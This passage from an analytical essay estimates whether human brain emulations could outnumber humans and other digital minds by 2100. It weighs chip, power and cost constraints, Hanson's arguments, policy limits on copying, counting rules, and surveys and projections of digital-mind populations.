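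### When other AI is cheaper

All of this depends on emulations being the cheapest workers available. Hanson wrote in 1994 that the upload era would end once human-level AI ran at a competitive cost. He assumed that other AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived. That looks much less plausible now, because by 2026 AI models could write a report for a few cents and nobody had emulated a roundworm.

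The 2026 memo on emulation and AI compares the two. A leading AI model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents. An emulation would need several hours at $40,000 an hour, making the document about a million times more expensive. The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of an AI model, each on 8 to 16 chips.

No employer will pay an emulation more than the price at which AI does the same job, so *w* in the condition for copying now has a ceiling. For an AI that runs on sixteen chips at $2 an hour each, the ceiling is $32 an hour, or less if the AI works faster than a person. Cheaper chips no longer help, because they reduce the emulation's costs and the AI's by the same proportion. To close the gap between them, engineers would have to cut the number of chips an emulation needs by a factor of a thousand or more while the number AI needs stayed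 the same. If future AI models need 100 chips each, the gap shrinks to about 200-fold, which is still far too wide.

Comparative advantage is a common reply to worries about automation. *Five Misunderstandings About AI's Labor Impacts* explains that people could all stay employed even if AI were better at every task, because each side would still gain by specialising. This gives humans some hope, since their brains don't take up room in a data centre. But an emulation needs chips, so its wage would have to cover what their owner could earn by running AI on them instead, which would always be more than the emulation could earn.

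### Hanson's replies

Hanson answered the objection in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*. He argued that computers have been overtaking human workers largely because computer hardware improves quickly while brains stay the same. Emulation removes that advantage by moving human minds onto the same hardware, so emulations should win back many of the jobs humans had lost. He added that old technologies usually survive alongside new ones. People still walk, build with wood and read paper books, and mental work is at least as varied as transport or building.

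Hanson's third argument is about software quality. He thinks brains integrate their abilities unusually well, whereas programmers build software from separate modules, which are quicker to write but decay sooner as the system grows and changes. In *Critical take on The Age of Em* (2016), a mailing-list exchange, he compared the brain to tangled financial code that has accumulated over decades and whose original source is lost. Copying such a system is possible, but extracting a clean general design from it would be very hard.

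He also considered it "pretty crazy" to expect one team to invent a general AI that suddenly outperformed everything else. Without such a leap, he thought emulations would find plenty of work when they arrived, and that his scenario would be useful even if they earned only 10 per cent of the world's income. In the book he had given at least a 5 per cent chance that his analysis would be a useful guide to the future. He now raised that to 80 per cent and offered to bet on it.

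In *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, Hanson reported two polls of his Twitter followers from August 2017. Only a quarter expected human-like software to lose badly to familiar kinds of software. Most who thought it would lose expected new kinds of software to appear. He regarded this as general faith in change rather than a specific reason to bet against human minds.

Large AI models are a new kind of software. Developers train them on data instead of writing them module by module, so Hanson's account of why ordinary software decays applies to them only loosely. The hardware argument also has a gap, because running on the same type of chip as AI models doesn't help an emulation that needs a thousand times as many chips. Hanson may well have been right that no single team would leap ahead of everyone else, but gradual progress by many companies is just as bad for emulations if it is complete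 before they arrive.

The argument from variety is harder to dismiss, because some jobs may suit a human mind for reasons nobody has foreseen, and the first emulations could survive without winning many of them. But employers would want cheaper versions. A reader of Hanson's second post predicted that companies would remove whatever a job didn't require, so a help-line emulation would lose its sensitivity to insults, and a programmer would lose its sexuality and ambition. Hanson assumes that brains are too complex for more than small changes. If he is wrong, the emulations that remained competitive might be too altered to count as copies of any person.

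Hanson presented the scenario again at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico, recorded as *The Age of EM* (2026). In the podcast interview *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), he still argued that large software systems inevitably decay, and he warned that falling human populations might stall innovation. A long stall would delay AI, which supports his case that emulations could come first, but it would also delay emulations, making them less likely to be common by 2100.

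### Copies that nobody hires

Emulations could still multiply if people wanted them for reasons other than their labour. The most obvious customers are people who don't want to die. At today's prices, running one emulation would cost $350 million a year, and paying that indefinitely would take a $17.5 billion investment fund earning 2 per cent after inflation. A 200-fold fall in cost would reduce the bill to $1.75 million a year, still far more than most people could pay. A 10,000-fold fall would reduce it to $35,000 a year, which a fund of $1.75 million could cover. Many homeowners in expensive cities could manage that, if scanning had become affordable too.

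People who upload to avoid death would each add only one emulation. If 100 million people died every year from 2070 and all of them uploaded, there would be 3 billion emulations by 2100, well below any likely number of living humans. For emulations to outnumber living humans, people would have to make copies, have digital children, or start uploading much earlier.

Rich people might copy themselves out of vanity, or to have managers they trusted running their businesses. Hanson expects such lineages to lose out in the long run, but they would only have to last until 2100 to be counted. A fortune of $1 trillion, earning 2 per cent, could support about 570,000 emulations at $35,000 a year each. Supporting billions would take much cheaper computing or the budget of a large state. Governments might have other motives, such as making loyal officials or soldiers. Political parties would also have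 a motive if every copy had a vote, which is why Shulman and Bostrom want copies to share one vote.

Some customers may specifically want a human mind. *The End of Work*, from the American Enterprise Institute, argues that richer societies often pay more for the human touch, and gives live music, personal trainers and human carers as examples. Emulations might not benefit much from this, because someone who wants a human carer probably wants one with a human body, and living humans would be available for the job. Emulations would appeal more to customers who want one specific person, such as a dead novelist or a trusted family doctor, though this sort of demand rarely calls for a million copies.

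The 2026 memo discusses a more serious use for emulations, which is copying trusted people to supervise powerful AI. It describes emulations as probably unsuited to the job because they would be slow and expensive, and small errors in the model could distort their judgement.

Finally, a society might create minds because it thinks more good lives make the world better. Many moral views imply this, and Shulman and Bostrom think a compromise could satisfy almost everyone. If digital minds received 99.99 per cent of resources and humans received 0.01 per cent, humans could still be far richer than they are now because the total would be so large.

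This reasoning supports digital minds in general much better than it supports emulations. Shulman and Bostrom argue that engineers could design minds that get far more well-being than a human mind from the same resources. These minds could lack boredom, most pain, and the large parts of the brain that process fine visual detail. A government that wanted as much happiness as possible would therefore choose emulations only if it valued human minds for their own sake or doubted that any other digital mind was conscious.

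### Bans, quotas and refusal

A government could ban uploading, or allow it but restrict copying. Hanson doubts that either policy would last without a world government or strong international agreements, because some country would allow what others prohibited. People might also copy themselves in secret. *The Age of Em* says that strong global coordination could prevent mass copying, but that enforcement would need surveillance that is hard to manage.

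Enforcement would be easiest at the beginning, because an emulation that fills a data centre is hard to hide and only a few companies make the chips. If the hardware shrank to the size of a cabinet, inspectors would have much more trouble. Thieves are another problem. Hanson warned in *If Uploads Come First* that an emulation who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of enslaved duplicates. He later argued that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves, although that wouldn't deter a thief with other motives.

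Hanson also thinks that delaying emulations with a ban would make the eventual change more sudden, because computers would keep improving while the ban lasted, and would give the first people to upload a bigger lead over everyone else. This is a reason to prefer an early, gradual start only for people who believe the change is coming anyway. If AI has already taken the jobs, banning copying would mean giving up much less, and governments might find the ban easier to maintain.

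Bonds and quotas would limit numbers directly. If upkeep were $35,000 a year, a law requiring people to guarantee it would require $1.75 million per copy, which would end casual copying. A right to a minimum income could limit copying or encourage it, depending on who pays. If employers have to pay, *m* in the copying condition goes up and copying stops sooner. If the state pays every emulation that exists, it funds each new copy, and the number of copies is likely to explode. A right not to be deleted would also make copies more expensive, and it would rule out most spurs, since whoever started one for an hour's work would have to support it indefinitely.

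People's refusal to be uploaded would limit a population of copied workers the least. Most philosophers in the survey described earlier thought uploading would be death, and a destructive scan would probably put off many other people too. That could keep uploading rare as a way of escaping death, but it wouldn't stop an employer who needed only a thousand volunteers to copy.

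## What a majority in 2100 would require

To be the majority in 2100, emulations would have to outnumber humans and all other digital minds combined. In its 2024 projection, still current in 2026, the United Nations expects the human population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Ten years earlier, it had expected 700 million more people in 2100. *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), a set of projections from the Austrian research institute IIASA, puts the 2100 population at about 10 billion in its central scenario. The highest of its four scenarios for that year is only 1.6 times the lowest, so the number of humans is easier to project than the number of digital minds.

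If there are no other digital minds, a majority would require slightly more than 10 billion emulations. How hard that is to reach depends on what counts as an emulation.

### What counts as one emulation

Imagine that in 2100 there are 12 billion running emulations, all of them copies of the same 1,000 people. To save money, they run at a tenth of human speed. Another 30 billion are paused in storage. With 10.2 billion humans, the emulations' share of all minds could be almost anything:

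| Counting rule | Emulations counted | Share of all minds |
|---|---|---|
| Every running emulation | 12 billion | 54% |
| Running and paused emulations | 42 billion | 80% |
| One for each person scanned | 1,000 | About 0.00001% |
| Weighted by experience per year | 1.2 billion | 11% |

Counting one mind for each person scanned is too strict, because copies soon develop different thoughts and memories. A milder rule would count copies as one mind only while they are in exactly the same state and receive exactly the same input. That would barely change the total, because such copies would do identical work and few people would pay for the second.

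Counting paused emulations, which have no experiences, would make a majority too easy to reach. Someone could declare that one emulation file stood for 10 billion identical paused people, and this would need no extra storage.

Weighting by experience is the most defensible rule if the point of counting minds is to find out who does most of the living. An emulation running at five times real time would count as five minds, and one running at a tenth of real time as a tenth of a mind. Under a simple headcount, running emulations more slowly would raise the number that the same chips could support. Ten billion emulations could take turns on a five-hundredth of the chips they would need to run continuously in real time, and they would still count as ten billion minds, though each would experience only about 17 hours in all of 2100.

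The sums below are for minds running on a single date, with every emulation running continuously in real time, so a headcount and a weighted count agree. Counting every mind that ran at some point in the year would inflate the total, since 10 billion copies that lasted one day each would average only about 27 million running at once.

### Chips for 10 billion emulations

At the earlier estimate of 20,000 H100 chips per emulation, 10 billion emulations would require 2×10^14 chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that the world would have AI chips equivalent to 100 million H100s by December 2027, ten times the stock in March 2025. Reaching two million times the 2027 stock by 2100 would take 21 doublings in 72 years, or one about every three and a half years.

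The forecast has held up fairly well so far. It implies about 22 million H100-equivalents for March 2026, and *Largest AI Data Center*, by the research group Epoch AI, put the stock at 20.2 million at the end of that month. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026) reported that some 60 large sites had 12 million H100-equivalents, or about 27 per cent of deployed AI computing, which would make the total 44 million. That is probably too high, because some of the 60 sites are still under construction. At 20,000 chips each, the world's stock could run between 1,000 and 2,200 emulations.

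The stock of AI computing capacity is growing much faster than required. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts growth in total capacity at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months. At one doubling every nine months, 21 doublings would take about 16 years. Rising spending alone can't sustain that growth for long, so most of the increase would have to come from better and cheaper chips.

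At today's computer rental prices, 10 billion emulations would cost $3.5×10^18 a year, roughly 30,000 times the output of the world economy. If people were willing to spend a tenth of present world output on them, each emulation would have to cost about $1,200 a year, or 290,000 times less than now. If the price of computing keeps falling tenfold every 6.4 years for another 35 years, emulations will reach that price around 2061, which would make money a smaller obstacle than today's prices suggest.

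One weakness in these comparisons is that an H100-equivalent measures processing speed, but the figure of 20,000 depends on memory. If memory improves more slowly than processing speed, each emulation will need more than 20,000 H100-equivalents.

A less detailed model would need fewer chips. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the roadmap's figure for modelling groups of neurons, about 15 H100s could do the arithmetic, but holding the model's 50 terabytes of memory would take 625. Only a mind that needed far less memory could run on 15 chips, and it probably wouldn't be an emulation. If its calculations also suited the chip's fastest circuits, as those of AI models do, it might need just one.

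| Type of mind | Chips each | Chips for 10 billion | Doublings from 100 million | Power at 700 watts a chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-compartment emulation | 20,000 | 2×10^14 | 21 | 140,000 terawatts |
| Neuron-population model | 625 | 6×10^12 | 16 | 4,400 terawatts |
| 10^15 FLOP/s with little memory | 15 | 1.5×10^11 | 11 | 105 terawatts |
| The same, suited to AI circuits | 1 | 10^10 | 7 | 7 terawatts |

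### Electricity and heat

Power would be a greater obstacle than the number of chips. The assumption of 700 watts is realistic, since The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the demand of the whole stock at over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, or about 700 watts for each H100-equivalent. Ten billion detailed emulations would draw 1.4×10^17 watts, more than four-fifths of the roughly 1.7×10^17 watts of sunlight that reach Earth (Newberry 2021, *How many lives does the future hold?*).

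To supply that with solar panels, engineers would have to cover nearly the whole planet. Nuclear reactors would take up less room, but all their output would end up as heat. Earth absorbs about 1.2×10^17 watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount into space. Another 1.4×10^17 watts would more than double the heat it has to radiate and warm the surface by over 50 °C.

Either the chips have to become more efficient, or most of the emulations have to run somewhere other than Earth. The world's power stations produce about 3.5 terawatts on average. Divided among 10 billion emulations, that is 350 watts each, which would require a 40,000-fold improvement in efficiency. Using a tenth of the world's electricity is more reasonable, but would require a 400,000-fold improvement, to 35 watts each, compared with about 20 watts for a human brain.

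These improvements amount to 15 and 19 doublings, or one every four to five years until 2100. Servers and cooling would add about one more. The Landauer limit doesn't rule this out, because with event-driven updates the minimum power for such an emulation is only about a watt. Growth in electricity generation would replace only about three of the doublings in efficiency. World generation roughly doubled between 2000 and 2024, and at that rate it would be about eight times higher by 2100.

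### The latest possible start

Suppose that 1,000 emulations are already running and that copying them has become affordable. To reach 10 billion, their number must grow 10-million-fold:

log₂(10^10 / 10^3) ≈ 23.3 doublings

With one doubling a year, the growth has to begin by late 2076. The deadline moves a long way if the pace is different:

| Time to double | Time from 1,000 to 10 billion | Latest start |
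|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 years | Early 2098 |
| 6 months | 12 years | 2088 |
| 1 year | 23 years | Late 2076 |
| 2 years | 47 years | 2053 |
| 3 years | 70 years | 2030 |
| 15 years | 349 years | Already too late |

The first row shows the pace Hanson predicts for an emulation economy, and the last shows roughly the pace of today's economy. Yearly doubling is slower than the recent growth in AI chips, but it would have to continue for 23 years.

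Starting with a thousand emulations is also demanding, because at present they would need 20 million H100s, about as many as the world had in March 2026. Starting with a single emulation adds ten doublings, so at one doubling a year, the first would have to be running and starting to multiply by late 2066.

These deadlines make the forecasts of a first emulation look less encouraging. The median neuroscientist in the survey described earlier was only 10 per cent confident that anyone would have emulated a human by 2075. On that view, the chance of reaching 10 billion by yearly doubling is below 10 per cent, because the first emulation is unlikely to be cheap enough to copy straight away. Emulation arrives much earlier in Sandberg's model, by about 2072 in half of all runs. If there were only 1,000 emulations in 2090, their number would have to double every five months to reach 10 billion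 by 2100.

Growth could be that fast if the hardware already existed. Experts in Caviola and Saad's 2025 survey called this situation a compute overhang. A world that had built 2×10^14 H100-equivalents for AI could go from 1,000 emulations to 10 billion about as quickly as it could copy the files. But the chips' owners would need a reason to run emulations on them instead of AI, and it is hard to imagine one if AI does the same work with a thousandth of the chips.

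### How many other digital minds there might be

Emulations would also have to outnumber any AI systems that count as minds. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how many such AI systems there could be by 2050. It counts systems, conscious or not, that have enough of five observable traits: lasting goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn and change, and flexible intelligence.

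He estimated how many customers each possible use of digital minds would have, from virtual friends and tutors to robot pets and characters in simulated worlds. The medians add up to 1.3 billion digital minds in 2050, but the means add up to 12 billion because a few uses could become enormous. The high estimate is 91 billion, but it assumes that every use reaches the top of its range at once.

Uploads contribute little to these totals. Shiller groups them with chatbots trained on a dead person's messages in a category called avatars, which stand in for people who have died. He expects the category to remain niche because most of its customers would be people facing death.

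Even if these populations stopped growing in 2050, they would raise the target for 2100:

| Other digital minds | Emulations needed for a majority |
|---|---|
| None | More than 10.2 billion |
| 1.3 billion (Shiller's median) | More than 11.5 billion |
| 12 billion (Shiller's mean) | More than 22 billion |
| 91 billion (Shiller's high estimate) | More than 101 billion |

The median case adds little because Shiller expects it to consist mostly of friends and assistants, and people want only so many of those. Research and simulated worlds have no such limit. Some AI agents might also reproduce if governments let them, which Shiller left out of the model.

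The counting rule matters at least as much here as it does for copies. One AI model on one set of chips might provide a hundred people with a virtual friend each. Shiller would count a hundred minds because there are a hundred relationships, but someone who counted running programs might find only one. Virtual friends would also be idle most of the time. If each were active six hours a week, as Shiller guesses, a billion of them would be active for as many hours as 36 million minds that never stopped. Weighting minds by experience would therefore favour any emulations that ran all day.

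The hardware disadvantage of emulations would be difficult to overcome. If each AI mind used 16 chips, as some AI models do now, and each emulation used 20,000, emulations would need 99.92 per cent of all the chips just to equal the AI minds in number. They would need an even larger share to outnumber AI minds and humans combined. Shiller also gives an illustrative figure of 2×10^25 FLOP/s for the world's AI computing in 2050. At 1.4×10^19 FLOP/s per emulation, all of that computing could run only about 1.4 million emulations.

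### What the 2025 survey found

Caviola and Saad asked specifically about conscious minds. They defined a digital mind as any computer system that is capable of experience and can benefit or suffer at least roughly as much as a typical human. Their respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, and 7 professional forecasters.

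The median respondent gave these chances that somebody would have created one:

| By the end of | Chance |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

The median estimate for 2040 was about 50 per cent among both the digital minds researchers and the AI specialists, 35 per cent among the philosophers and other academics, and 15 per cent among the forecasters. Seven forecasters are too few to be conclusive, but they had the most practice at estimating such chances and were probably the least invested in the subject.

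Respondents estimated what kind of system the first digital mind would be, but not what share of all digital minds would be emulations. The median estimates were 15 per cent for a brain simulation, 50 per cent for a machine-learning system such as a language model, 10 per cent for anything else, and 20 per cent that no digital mind would ever exist. If one is ever created, the average estimates, rather than the medians, put the chance that the first is a brain simulation at slightly less than a quarter. The category is also broader than human emulation, since a simulated mouse brain could qualify if its capacity for welfare were high enough.

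Respondents favoured machine learning because it already exists and attracts nearly all the money, while large brain-simulation projects have missed their goals. One respondent thought emulations would come first only if the effort to make conscious AI stalled.

Coming first would give AI minds a long lead, though they might not end up the most numerous. Respondents estimated how quickly digital minds would multiply if the first were a machine-learning system created by 2040. In the median estimates, digital minds would reach the combined welfare capacity of a million humans after two years, a billion after five and a trillion after ten. The mean times were far longer because a minority expected this to take centuries or never happen.

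If the median estimate is right, AI minds could match the welfare capacity of a trillion humans by 2050. If each had about the capacity of one person, there would be a trillion of them, and emulations would need to number more than a trillion to be the majority. At today's efficiency, a trillion emulations would need over 80 times the power in the sunlight that reaches Earth. There would be fewer AI minds if each had a much greater capacity than a human, but most respondents doubted that minds with over a thousand times human capacity would contribute much of the total in the first decade.

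Emulations escape this competition only if people don't make many AI minds or if AI systems turn out not to be conscious. The second possibility is plausible. The median respondent gave an 88 per cent chance that brain simulations could in principle have experiences, and 70 per cent for machine-learning systems. Anyone who holds both views must give at least an 18 per cent chance that brain simulations can be conscious and machine-learning systems can't. Billions of AI friends and assistants then wouldn't count, and emulations would only have to outnumber humans and any conscious machines of other kinds. But this requires a fairly specific theory of consciousness, in which consciousness depends on something like the brain's organisation but can arise on the same chips that run a chatbot.

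### Most minds that will ever live

Newberry quotes Nick Bostrom's 2014 estimates that, over the whole future, at least 10^35 human lives could exist if they were all biological, and at least 10^58 if they could be digital. Newberry's own estimates cover four sizes of civilisation. The largest, the "affectable universe", includes every galaxy that our actions could still influence.

| Where people live | Biological lives | Digital lives |
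|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^45 |
| Affectable universe | 10^45 | 10^54 |

Each entry multiplies the number of lives per century by the number of centuries. For biological humans on Earth, Newberry assumes 11 billion lives a century for a million years, or about 110 trillion. For digital minds, he divides 1 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth by 12 watts per mind, which gives 140 trillion minds at a time. (His text gives a brain's consumption as 20 watts, which would reduce the total to 85 trillion.) With today's chips, the same sunlight would run about 120 million emulations, so these estimates depend on a millionfold improvement in efficiency.

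The digital advantage in the last two rows is too large. Newberry says he found the biological capacity of the Milky Way by multiplying the Solar System's capacity, 20 quintillion, by the number of stars. With 100 billion stars, that gives about 10^30 lives a century, but he uses 10^25. Correcting the error reduces the digital advantage from a billionfold to about ten-thousandfold. Digital minds would still be the overwhelming majority if people used even a hundredth of their resources to run them.

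None of this shows that the digital minds would be emulations. Bostrom assumed emulations because he wanted a cautious estimate of how many minds could exist, and Newberry points out that engineers could design digital people who waste less energy. Over millions of years, these designs would have plenty of time to replace emulations, unless people kept choosing to run copies of human brains for their own sake.

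The human population may also shrink. In IIASA's central scenario, it falls to 4.2 billion by 2300, although the four scenarios range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. So even if 5 billion emulations were not a majority in 2100, they might outnumber humans by 2300 without increasing in number.

Newberry counts human lifetimes' worth of living, so an emulation that ran for a million years would count as 10,000 lives, even though it is one mind. If all 140 trillion digital minds on Earth lasted the full million years, their total would stay at 140 trillion, not much more than the 110 trillion biological humans who would be born and die in that time. Short-lived copies would raise the number of minds. Chips that start a new one-day copy every morning produce 36,500 minds a century, compared with one if they run a single immortal emulation.
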